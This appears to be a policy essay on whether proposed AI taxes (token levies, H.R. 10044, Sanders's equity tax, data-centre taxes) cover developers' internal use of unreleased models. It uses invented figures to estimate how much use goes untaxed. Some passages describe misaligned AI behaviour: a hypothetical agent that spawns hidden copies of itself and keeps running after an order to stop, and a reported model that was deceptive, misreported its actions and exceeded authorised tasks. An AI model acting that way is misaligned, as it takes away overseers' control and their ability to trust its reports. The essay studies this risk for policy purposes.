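# Internal Use of AI Models by Their Developers and the Design of Usage-Based Risk Taxes

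## What usage-based risk taxes and internal deployment are

A usage-based risk tax is a charge on AI developers or their customers that rises with how much a model runs. It is meant to make them take account of the danger that people lose control of AI systems, which would otherwise fall on everyone else. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for the company's work, either before the public can use the model or without ever releasing it. Most designs for a tax on AI use count something that a customer buys, so they miss internal deployment, which involves no sale.

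### Corrective taxes

Suppose a litre of petrol costs $1.50, and the fumes from burning it do 30 cents' worth of harm to people who live along the road. A driver who values a one-litre trip at $1.60 will make it, even though its total cost is $1.80. A tax of 30 cents a litre raises the driver's price to $1.80, so he stays at home, while a driver who values the same trip at $3 pays the tax and still goes. The tax prevents only trips worth less than their full cost. Economists call this a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou, who argued for it in 1920, using factory smoke as one of his examples.

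*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists three ways a company may respond to such a tax. It can do less of the taxed activity, switch to a substitute, or raise its prices, which leads its customers to cut back. Switching helps only if the substitute is less harmful. If the same harm continues somewhere the tax does not apply, the government collects less money without reducing the harm.

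The tax base is the quantity that the government taxes, litres in the example. The taxable event is the act that makes the tax due, such as the sale at the pump. Litres can be used without a taxable event. A refinery that runs its lorries on its own petrol produces the same fumes for its neighbours as any other user, but without a sale at the pump. The refinery owes nothing on those litres if the taxable event is the pump sale, but it has to pay if the taxable event is fuel leaving the storage tank.

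The rate can also be set either as a fixed sum per unit (a unit tax) or as a percentage of the price (a value tax, or *ad valorem* tax). When petrol is $1.50 a litre, a unit tax of 30 cents and a value tax of 20% raise the same amount. If the price falls to $1, the unit tax still raises 30 cents a litre but the value tax raises only 20, even though each litre pollutes as much as before. A unit tax is therefore usually better for correcting harm, provided that each unit does roughly the same harm. That is more or less true of litres of petrol, but it may not be true of units of AI use, because a small model summarising emails and a developer's strongest model working on its training code can produce the same amount of text.

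The best-known usage-based design is the "token tax" that Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose in *Position*. A token is the unit of text or other data that a model reads or produces, often a short word or part of one. Despite its name, the token tax is a value tax, charged as a percentage of the provider's bill, so a 10% rate on a $1 bill yields 10 cents. Yet one of their arguments for it applies to a unit tax, which shows how easily the two kinds of rate get mixed up. They compare tokens with FLOPs, the elementary arithmetic operations that a chip performs, and point out that a provider who finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the FLOPs would pay half as much FLOP tax and the same token tax. When the tax is a percentage of the bill, the token tax stays the same only if the provider keeps its price the same, and a provider whose computing costs have halved may well lower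 it.

The distinction matters even more for a developer's internal use, because a percentage tax is calculated from a price, and internal use has no price unless the law assigns one. Faivre and Cen make the same point about hardware, writing that a tax that also covered a company's use of its own data centres would make sense only as a unit tax.

### Why tax use, and why count tokens

The obvious alternative is to tax training, the process that produces the model. Regulation already has a precedent for this focus, since the EU's AI Act and a 2023 executive order by President Biden both used the computing power used in training as a rough measure of a model's capability and risk. But a training tax is charged only once, and its size doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards. Two models with the same training bill would owe the same tax, even if one were never run and the other ran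 in thousands of copies. A broad training tax would also fall on companies that take somebody else's model and train it a little further for their own purposes, which Faivre and Cen consider mostly useful.

Their own rule of thumb is to tax close to the user when harm grows with use and buyers respond to price and have less harmful alternatives, and to tax further upstream when the harm arises in production and is hard to undo. Loss of control does not fit clearly into either category. A model has to run before it can act against its operators' wishes, which supports taxing use. But the harm may be irreversible, and some of that use happens during production, in the developer's own research. The case for taxing use is therefore reasonable, but it applies to all use, including use that no customer pays for.

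Designs cover only customers' use because it is easy to count, and a tax authority needs a number it can check. Developers commonly bill by the token, so the count appears on an invoice that the customer also holds. If the model runs on a rented cloud, the cloud company has its own records too. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies do the checking, because they already log how much computing each client uses and whether the client is training or running models. The number of users comes from subscriptions, and revenue comes from accounts that auditors already examine.

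None of these precisely measures what models do. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the developer's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. One subscriber may ask for a recipe while another runs AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of tasks by themselves, all night. Revenue changes with the price. More importantly, all three numbers come from sales. They are easy to check because the customer has separate records of the transaction, but there is no customer when a developer's staff use the developer's own model.

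### A model from training to retirement

A typical frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, passes through six stages, and a sale can occur in two of them.

| Stage | What the model does | Does a sale occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Learns from data; in later phases also produces output that software or people score | No |
| Internal testing | Answers test questions and attempts trial tasks for the developer's evaluators | No |
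| Internal work | Writes code, runs experiments or makes training data for the developer | No |
| Limited access | Works for customers whom the developer has selected | Yes, if they pay |
| General release | Serves the public through an app, a cloud service or an API (a channel through which customers' software sends requests) | Yes, except for free use |
| Retirement | Leaves the market; the developer may keep running copies | No |

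Developers can keep a model internal for months before selling access to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, but notes that public evidence on such periods is thin. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it held back another model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and that customers would not get for months. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives this as one instance of a growing practice. Google's engineers use a coding assistant, trained on Google's proprietary data, that exists only inside the company. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has said that its single product will be a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that every model it builds on the way will very likely stay internal, in which case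 a tax on sales would raise nothing from the company until it reached that goal.

In practice, the stages also overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has disclosed that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later part of the model's development, after a 24-hour period of testing for misaligned behaviour. Training, testing and work were going on in the same months. Internal use also continues after release, when a developer's own engineers use the model alongside its customers, but only the customers' tokens are invoiced.

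Free use creates a similar but smaller gap. A person who uses a chatbot without paying generates tokens but no revenue, so a unit tax on all external tokens would cover the conversation, but a tax charged as a percentage of the bill would not.

### Internal deployment, privileged access and loss of control

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same words but distinguish it from development by requiring that the system be functioning and doing useful work. For example, OpenAI's researchers used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Charnock and colleagues, who cite that case, define internal deployment by the model's task rather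 than by exclusivity. They consider a model internally deployed if it does work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, such as machine-learning engineering, evaluations or making training data, whether or not customers can also use it. They call models that nobody outside the developer can use "unreleased".

The difference matters for a tax because, under the exclusive definition, a model leaves the category on the day it is released, even though the developer keeps using it internally as before and still without a sale. It is therefore useful to separate internal deployment, which covers the period before release and models that are never released, from internal use, which covers everything a developer does with its own models, released or not.

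Privileged access is permission for a model to act on its developer's code, training systems, security systems or model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). For example, a coding agent that a customer uses to work on their own website may also be able, inside the developer, to read the company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. Kwon and Casper list all three among the permissions that outside users never get. Stix and colleagues instead use "privileged access" to describe which employees, teams or AI systems may use a model before its release. They discuss what the model itself may access as "affordances", and in April 2025 they found no public evidence of what affordances developers were granting their models.

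Loss of control is harder to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared definitions from across the field and found no common one. The strictest describe something close to a catastrophe. Under the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as given in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a broader definition, in which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and technically includes a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails.

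A workable middle definition covers situations in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them. For example, an engineer orders an agent to end an experiment, but the agent has already started copies of itself on machines the engineer does not know about, and the copies keep running. This qualifies even if someone finds the copies a week later and no great damage follows. A chatbot that insults a customer does not qualify, because the operator can switch it off. The choice of definition affects how anyone could set a tax rate. Under the strict definition, the harm is a rare disaster whose probability is close to guesswork, whereas the middle definition includes smaller incidents that a regulator might at least be able to count.

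### The question for a tax designer

Taxing this risk raises two separate questions. The first is whether a tax on external use, meaning use by customers or the public, misses the use that carries most of the loss-of-control risk. The second is whether a government can tax internal use at all, when there is no buyer, bill or price. Internal use could carry most of the risk and still be nearly impossible to measure, or it could be easy to measure but hardly worth taxing.

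Most people who now propose AI taxes want to raise revenue or remedy job loss. Irwin and colleagues propose the token tax as a response to unemployment, shrinking public budgets and inequality, which they distinguish from the dangers of growing AI capability that safety researchers usually study. They limit the tax to final consumption to avoid discouraging investment in AI, and by that reasoning a developer's own use should go untaxed. Faivre and Cen include loss of control among the harms that AI companies impose on others, but the designs they work through in detail concern lost payroll taxes and the electricity and water that data centres consume. Such proposals were not designed as risk taxes, so one that fails as a risk tax can still be a good way to raise money.

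## Checking what a proposed tax reaches

Whether a tax covers internal deployment depends on what act triggers it, who has to pay, what it measures and what it exempts. Public debate about AI taxes tends to focus on who pays. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups its options by whether data centre operators, AI companies, employers or somebody else would pay, and none of its 34 headings names a developer's use of its own models. But a company can be liable for a tax and still owe nothing on a particular activity. For example, a refinery owes nothing on the petrol its own lorries burn when the tax is due at the pump.

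One way to compare the proposals is to apply each to the same hypothetical month, using invented figures. A developer finishes a model, keeps it from the public and uses it for the company's own AI research for 30 days. The model reads and writes 1 trillion tokens, for which customers would have paid $5 million at $5 per million tokens. Its servers draw one megawatt throughout, or 720,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in total, and would have cost $1.5 million to rent. The test is whether the developer owes more tax than if the model had stayed switched off.

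This test is stricter than asking whether the developer pays the tax at all. A flat annual charge of $1 billion on every AI company would affect developers but give them no reason to run an unreleased model for three weeks instead of four.

### Token taxes charged at the sale

The developer would owe nothing on the research model's trillion tokens under the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose. The tax is due "at the point of sale" as a percentage of the customer's bill, and the research model has no customer. In one place they also describe the tax as falling on tokens used during inference, which, taken alone, would cover all trillion tokens, but their collection procedure starts from billed tokens.

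Treating the developer as its own customer would not make internal use taxable, because the tax covers only final consumption. Irwin and colleagues give a chatbot that one business supplies to another as an example of something that should go untaxed, and a model that writes training code for its developer's next model is at least as clearly a business input. Covering internal use would therefore require changing both what triggers the tax and the exemption for business inputs.

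Irwin and colleagues would also exempt AI companies whose revenue does not exceed a set threshold, to spare small and medium-sized firms. A laboratory that sells nothing would be exempt at any threshold, even if it spent billions on computing.

Two parts of the proposal are relevant to internal use, but neither extends the tax to it. Irwin and colleagues worry about companies that run models privately, and they recommend research into detecting this through the hardware. However, they have in mind customers that switch to a downloaded open-source model to avoid buying tokens from an API, and the developer in the test case was never a customer. They also want the same auditing duties to apply when the cloud company and the AI developer are a single firm. That might produce records of the firm's internal runs, but the runs would remain untaxed.

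Mark Cuban, the American investor, has suggested a levy of under 50 cents per million tokens on commercial providers. Unlike the token tax of Irwin and colleagues, this is a unit tax, so it can be calculated without a price for unsold tokens. At 50 cents, the developer would owe $500,000 for the research month.

Cuban's terms specify a payer, a unit and a maximum rate, but not what triggers the tax, so it is unclear whether the developer would owe that amount. If a provider owes the tax when it sells tokens, the developer owes nothing for the research month. If a provider owes it on every token its servers process, the developer owes the full amount, because the rest of its business makes it a commercial provider. The word "commercial" suggests a tax on sales. It also means that a developer with no commercial service might not count as a provider under either version.

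### H.R. 10044: tokens sold or tokens processed

Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) in the House on 6 August 2026. The bill would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs. The tax rates would rise with unemployment.

The bill's supporters have described its tax sometimes as a tax on sales and sometimes as a tax on use, and only a tax on use would reach the research model, whose trillion tokens are all used internally. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from Rep. Greg Casar's office, describes a tax that companies pay on the higher of two amounts, the value of the tokens "they sell" or their revenue from selling AI products. In a New York Times interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar likewise called both amounts measurements of how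 much AI companies "are selling". He said that taxing the higher one stops companies from lowering their bills by redefining a token. But in the press release, his co-sponsor Valerie Foushee speaks of taxing tokens "used by large AI companies", and the official long title in the U.S. Congress record of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) refers to a tax on "token usage".

The fullest account of the formula comes from PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation. A covered company would calculate two amounts each year and pay the larger:

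- The token amount is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed.
- The transaction amount is 3% of what it received for AI services, plus 3% of certain dealings with related parties.

These rates apply while the U-4 unemployment rate, which also counts people who have given up looking for work, is 5% or lower. Both rates rise when U-4 is above 5%.

"Processed" covers more than "sold", because a company's servers process tokens whether or not anyone pays for them. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) describes a covered person as one that develops a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks) or sells access to one. A developer with no customers could therefore be liable. On this reading, the month of research would add 2% of $5 million, or $100,000, to the token amount.

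For most commercial developers, though, counting internal tokens would not increase the tax, because they pay only the larger of the transaction amount and the token amount. Suppose a developer sells $1 billion worth of tokens a year, and their fair market value is what customers paid. Its transaction amount is $30 million and its token amount is $20 million, so it pays $30 million. The internal tokens raise the token amount to $20.1 million, which is still the smaller amount, so the tax remains $30 million.

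If *E* is the value of a developer's external sales and *I* is the value of its internal tokens, internal use raises the tax only when

2% × (*E* + *I*) > 3% × *E*, which simplifies to *I* > *E*/2.

The developer in the example could use $500 million worth of tokens internally each year without paying extra tax, and would pay 2% on anything above that. A laboratory with no sales would pay 2% from its first token. Even if the bill covers every processed token, two companies that run identical research models could therefore face very different charges, and the one with more customers could pay nothing extra. The cut-off equals external sales multiplied by (the transaction rate divided by the token rate, minus one), so it would move if unemployment changed the ratio between the two rates.

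The rule on related parties could change this result. In tax law, related parties are usually separate legal entities under common ownership, such as a parent company and its subsidiary. Suppose a research subsidiary owns the unreleased model and charges its parent $5 million to use it. If the bill counts that as a covered transaction, the transaction amount rises by 3% of $5 million, or $150,000, from the first token. But if the researchers and the model belong to a single legal entity, there is no second party and so probably no transaction. The tax would then depend on how the company arranges its subsidiaries, which doesn't affect what the model can do.

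PRIA also lists an exclusion for some research and nonprofit uses. An exclusion limited to universities would not affect the developer, but one that covered research in general could exempt almost all of the model's use that month, because the model was used for AI research.

The bill taxes some uses that involve no sale. According to Casar's office, a company that deploys an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would pay the tax itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A bank that downloads a model to replace its call centre could owe tax even though it buys no tokens. This shows that the sponsors were prepared to tax in-house use, at least when it threatens jobs, but not that they meant to tax a developer's use of its own closed model. An unreleased model that helps existing researchers work faster also may not reduce workforce costs.

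It is therefore unclear whether the bill would tax a developer's own use of its models. Casar's descriptions suggest it would not, while PRIA's summary of the formula suggests some tax on that use at some companies. The answer depends on how the bill defines "covered transaction", how it treats related parties and which research it excludes. None of the summaries includes these details, so a reviewer should check the bill before relying on either answer.

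### Sanders's tax on equity

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* refers to development more clearly than any other proposal here. The version published by his office applies to companies in the business of AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, advanced robotics or "AI services". It defines AI services as the "development, distribution, or sale" of a model trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year. The "or" means that a company that only develops such a model is included. The bill also borrows an existing tax rule under which research activity can count as a trade or business, which makes it harder for a laboratory to argue that it isn't in business yet.

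A company must also have more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from its AI businesses. The bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control, so a large group could not get under the threshold by moving its research into a subsidiary with no income. A stand-alone laboratory with no sales would still owe no tax, whatever models it runs internally.

The tax transfers half of a company's ownership to the government. The company issues the government as many new shares as already exist, so one with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. When it later issues shares to investors or staff, it owes the government an equal number, which keeps the government's holding at half.

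Sanders's proposal would tax the companies where internal deployment happens, but the share owed would not depend on that deployment. In the research month example, the developer would owe half its equity whether the model ran for 30 days or not at all. If the research made the company more valuable, the government's half would become more valuable too, but the existing shareholders would have shared the cost of the research in the same proportion. The tax therefore gives the developer no particular reason to run an unreleased model less.

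The shares could still affect internal use. A public commission would hold the government's voting rights and elect representatives to each company's board, who would pursue goals that include public safety, even at the expense of profit. These representatives could press a developer to delay or restrict an unreleased model. Their influence would come from ownership rather than from a charge that rises with use.

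### Taxes on electricity and data centres

A tax on something every model consumes, such as electricity, can apply even when the model has no customer. Representative Andrea Salinas's Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102, would charge 1 cent per kWh on electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxed kWh.

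The research month would add $7,200 if the servers are in a data centre above the size limit. That amount would not depend on whether the model is released, whether anyone pays for it or which subsidiary owns it. The bill text from Rep. Salinas's office, *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026), places the new tax on "data center electricity consumption". The word "consumption" could matter because a data centre can generate its own power with gas turbines on site. A tax on electricity sales would miss that power, just as a tax on token sales misses internal use, because nothing is sold in either case.

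However, electricity use is only loosely related to loss-of-control risk. The tax would charge the research model the same rate per kWh as a server that stores photographs. It is also small compared with the token taxes. At Cuban's ceiling, the token tax for the research month would be about 70 times the electricity tax, and a model would have to use 50 kWh per million tokens for the two to be equal. Salinas intends the money for public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste sites and infrastructure, and none of those purposes requires the tax to distinguish between computing jobs.

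Senator Ron Wyden's proposal is harder to classify because it would tax the revenue of data centres. In August 2026, Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published a white paper proposing a gross receipts tax on the operators of US data centres at a "low single-digit rate". A gross receipts tax takes a percentage of everything a business is paid, before subtracting costs. Wyden followed with a draft bill in the autumn. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes the bill's rate as still "to be determined", with a higher rate for data centres used by hyperscalers, the companies that run computing on the largest scale, such as Amazon and Google.

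For a developer that rents its servers, this tax would cover internal use. The developer sells no tokens during the research month, but it pays a cloud company $1.5 million, which is part of the cloud company's receipts. At an illustrative rate of 3%, the tax on that payment would be $45,000. The cloud company would owe it and could pass some or all of it on in the rent.

If the developer owns the data centre, nobody pays it for the month's computing, so a 3% tax on receipts would collect nothing. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) describes the draft as a tax on gross receipts "from data center services", and a company doesn't ordinarily have receipts from serving itself. The tax could therefore apply to a model's work in a rented data centre but not to the same work in an owned one, which would favour developers rich enough to build their own.

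Wyden may have anticipated this. According to Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026), the August proposal covers data centres that massive operators own, operate or rent, and those that major "payors" such as Amazon and Meta use. The white paper also promises mechanisms to prevent avoidance, which could include assigning a market rent to computing that a company supplies to itself. If the final bill contains such a rule, Wyden's tax would cover internal use at both kinds of developer. Without one, a data centre that Meta runs for itself would have no receipts to tax, even if Meta is named as a payor.

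Other senators have proposed taxes on data centres. Ruben Gallego's white paper proposes a higher rate, 10% of gross revenue, and raises the same question about owned servers. Mayer Brown describes Bernie Moreno's bill as a tax equal to the financial incentives a data centre has received from state and local governments. That amount depends on the subsidy rather than the computing, so another month of internal research normally wouldn't change it.

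These taxes also leave a geographic gap. Wyden's white paper covers data centres in the United States, and Tax Foundation analysts quoted by Leddy warn that his proposal could drive investment overseas. The token tax proposed by Irwin and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it applies where the customer is, so a sale to someone in Greece is taxable in Greece wherever the servers are. Internal use has no customer, so a tax on it needs another rule for deciding where the use takes place.

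Existing tax breaks may make internal research cheaper. According to Akin, a bipartisan group of House members asked the Treasury on 14 October to examine reports that companies were claiming the federal research credit for data centre development. If those reports are correct, the government is subsidising some of the computing that unreleased models run on. Wyden's draft would deny that credit to data centre investments, which could raise the cost of internal use without a new tax on it. However, a company would lose the credit on its investment rather than pay more each time it ran a model.

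These terms may soon change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and Wyden is due to become chairman of the Senate Finance Committee in 2027. H.R. 10044 had gained a fourth sponsor, Ro Khanna, by late August, but PRIA lists no recorded votes on it. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even a small change of wording, such as from tokens "sold" to tokens "processed", could change whether the tax covers internal use.

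### Tokens bought and tokens made

The last column below shows the extra tax for the imaginary month of research. The amounts depend on the invented figures, so whether an amount is above zero is more informative than its size.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who pays | What it measures | Main exemptions | Extra tax for the research month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and colleagues' token tax | Sale to a final user | Model provider | Percentage of the token bill | Business inputs; companies below a revenue threshold | $0 |
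| Cuban's levy | Not specified | Commercial providers | Tokens, at under 50 cents per million | Not specified | $0 if due on sales; up to $500,000 if due on every token |
| H.R. 10044 | Sale or processing, depending on the account | Companies that develop, modify or sell access to large models | The greater of 2% of token value and 3% of transaction value | Some research and nonprofit uses | Unsettled: from $0 to $150,000 |
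| Sanders's equity tax | Running an AI business above the threshold; later share issues | AI companies with over $200 million in receipts | Half of the company's equity | Companies below the threshold | $0 |
| Salinas's electricity tax | Electricity use in a data centre | Data centres | kWh, at 1 cent each | Centres of 1 megawatt or less | $7,200 |
| Wyden's receipts tax | Payment for data centre services | Data centre operators | Gross receipts, at a rate not yet set | Centres outside the US; those not tied to a large operator or user | $45,000 if rented, at 3%; $0 if owned, unless the law assigns a rent |

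A tax on token sales could raise very different amounts depending on whether a company buys its tokens or makes them. Meta's staff reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents per million tokens, the levy would come to $30 million if Meta had bought them all from outside providers, or about $365 million a year at the same pace. If Meta's own models had produced all of the tokens, the tax would raise nothing, even if the staff had done the same work with them.

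Meta builds its own models and can also buy access to other companies' models, and the total of 60 trillion tokens does not separate the two. The $30 million is therefore an upper limit on what Meta would owe, not an estimate. The tax would fall by $3 million for every 10% of the tokens that came from Meta's own models.

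## Estimating how much use stays inside the developer

A tax on sales misses a share of use equal to *I*/(*E* + *I*), where *E* is external use and *I* is internal use. If customers use 9 trillion tokens in a month and the developer's staff use 1 trillion, the tax misses 10%. A reviewer can estimate *E* fairly well from revenue but has to estimate *I* indirectly, from how long models run inside the developer before release, how much work they do there, and how much computing power the developer keeps for itself.

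### Time before release

Developers first run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their developers before release. OpenAI reportedly kept GPT-4 internal for six months. The known periods therefore range from six weeks to six months, but they cover only a handful of cases.

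The length of the period also depends on which event marks its end. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, which reports Anthropic's figures up to May 2026, describes Mythos Preview as unreleased, although Anthropic's cybersecurity initiative, Project Glasswing, was already using the model. For a tax on sales, the relevant period ends with the first paid use, which can come after the announcement but before general release.

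Some models are never released. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has a particularly high bar for models that it releases to users. A model could fall below that bar and still be good enough for the company's own engineers, but Jain's explanation doesn't show whether they kept using this one. The model may have been doing very little work, because OpenAI had just stopped its most powerful models from using tools after an incident involving a different internal model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1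 Astra release over safety concerns*.

The average wait for release is too short if it's calculated only from released models, because it leaves out every model that has been shelved or is still waiting, including those that will wait longest. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model that it had not released. The average would leave out that model too, although it had plainly done a lot of work.

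Even a perfect record of waiting times would show only when use goes untaxed, not how much. Suppose staff use 1 trillion tokens of a model each month, for six weeks before release and a year after it. Only 1.5 trillion of the 13.5 trillion internal tokens, or 11%, come before release. A reviewer who counted only the use before release would miss the other 89%. Waiting times are better for estimating how often staff have a stronger model than customers do. If a developer releases a new model every three months, each after six weeks of internal use, its staff have a stronger model nearly half the time.

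### Agents, research tasks and code

Much of the public evidence on internal activity comes from Anthropic. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there in August 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so it had between five and six agents per employee.

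Converting a number of agents into tokens requires an average number of tokens per agent, which could vary widely. If 30,000 agents each processed 1 million tokens a day, they would process 0.9 trillion in a month. At 20 million a day each, the total would be 18 trillion. An agent waiting for an experiment to finish may process almost none.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's model research and development Claude does. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of the task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. In "collaboration", Claude does "large chunks of work under close human direction". Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic said it did about 90% of its research and development in collaboration with Claude.

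The index counts work rather than use, so an agent that solves a problem at the first attempt could add as much to it as one that tries 500 approaches overnight and uses far more tokens. Anthropic also measured itself, and used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. That is a fair point, but it means outsiders cannot check the result.

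HotHardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, compared with low single digits before February 2025. By September its share of contributions was above 90%. As the share nears 100%, it becomes a less informative measure of internal use, because it can barely rise however much more the model is used.

The volume of code can keep rising. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, covering an amended filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, reports that average daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times its 2024 level. HotHardware's figure for the typical engineer one quarter earlier was only eight times. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a few engineers with many agents would raise the average far more than the typical figure.

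Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but they may understate how much the company uses Claude. Claude also reviews every proposed code change, runs experiments, processes training data and helps with safety audits. These tasks use tokens but don't necessarily add code.

### Computing for research and for customers

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Press reports had given $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it put the full research cost at $2 billion.

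The original numbers came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the final quarter. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. That also counts as external use, so customers' true share of the computing was probably larger.

The split later became more even. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 computing at roughly half for research and training and half for inference. A separate Epoch AI analysis assumed that 40% went to inference. OpenAI's audited accounts, first reported in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, allow a rough check. TechSpot gives the 2025 cost of revenue as $7.5 billion and says that $10.59 billion of research and development spending went to Microsoft. If the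 cost of revenue was all for inference and the Microsoft spending was all for research computing, inference made up 41% of the combined spending. Neither assumption is exactly right, since OpenAI also rents from other cloud companies.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025, so the part used for research and training would have roughly tripled even though its share fell from about 70% to 50%.

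The newest figures, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, show that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Those customers' share was at most 27% of the total, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use together. Anthropic runs everything on one shared pool of computing and does not disclose how it divides the costs among these uses.

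Only part of the $5.93 billion should be counted as internal deployment. A training run mostly adjusts a model's weights, and a half-trained model is not yet being used for the company's work. Research also includes many experiments that produce no usable model. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, or $500 million, went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating synthetic data and other research.

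Synthetic data is training material that a model writes. Producing it is inference, and Charnock and colleagues would count it as internal deployment. Research computing therefore includes some internal use, but the published totals do not show how much.

Let *R* be computing for research and training, *C* computing for customers, and *f* the unknown fraction of *R* that runs working models on the company's own tasks. The internal share of inference is then *fR*/(*fR* + *C*). The table assumes that *R* and *C* are equal for OpenAI in 2025. For Anthropic, it uses $5.93 billion for *R* and $3.02 billion for *C*, which includes free users.

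| Fraction of research computing that is internal use (assumed) | Internal share of inference, OpenAI 2025 | Internal share of inference, Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 9% | 16% |
| 30% | 23% | 37% |

A reviewer who knows only the split of computing could defend any row.

### Reasons to expect a small gap

Most models that developers build for sale reach the market, usually within months, and their customers then far outnumber the developer's staff. OpenAI serves about 1 billion people. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 11,900 of its customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year.

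The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in mid-2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was making 2.6 million public commits (saved sets of changes) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub. That count leaves out customers' private code. To match it, each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would have to make about 490 commits a week. But 30,000 agents would each need to make only about 12 a day, which a busy coding agent could plausibly manage.

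Anthropic also forgoes revenue when it uses its models internally, because it says customers want more computing than it can supply and it could sell them what its staff use. The company still considers internal use worthwhile, and its filing describes the computing devoted to it as "continuously accelerating our pace of development".

Counting customers can also overstate the external share of a model's work, because many of OpenAI's billion users may ask only a few short questions a week.

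### What is known about the internal share

No developer publishes what share of its inference is internal. In 2025, Stix and colleagues acknowledged a "significant information gap" about internal deployment, and the activity figures published since have only partly filled it.

Anthropic's amended filing comes closest to a measurement. The company valued its internal use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. Business Standard reports that, by that measure, internal use first exceeded monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026. It grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

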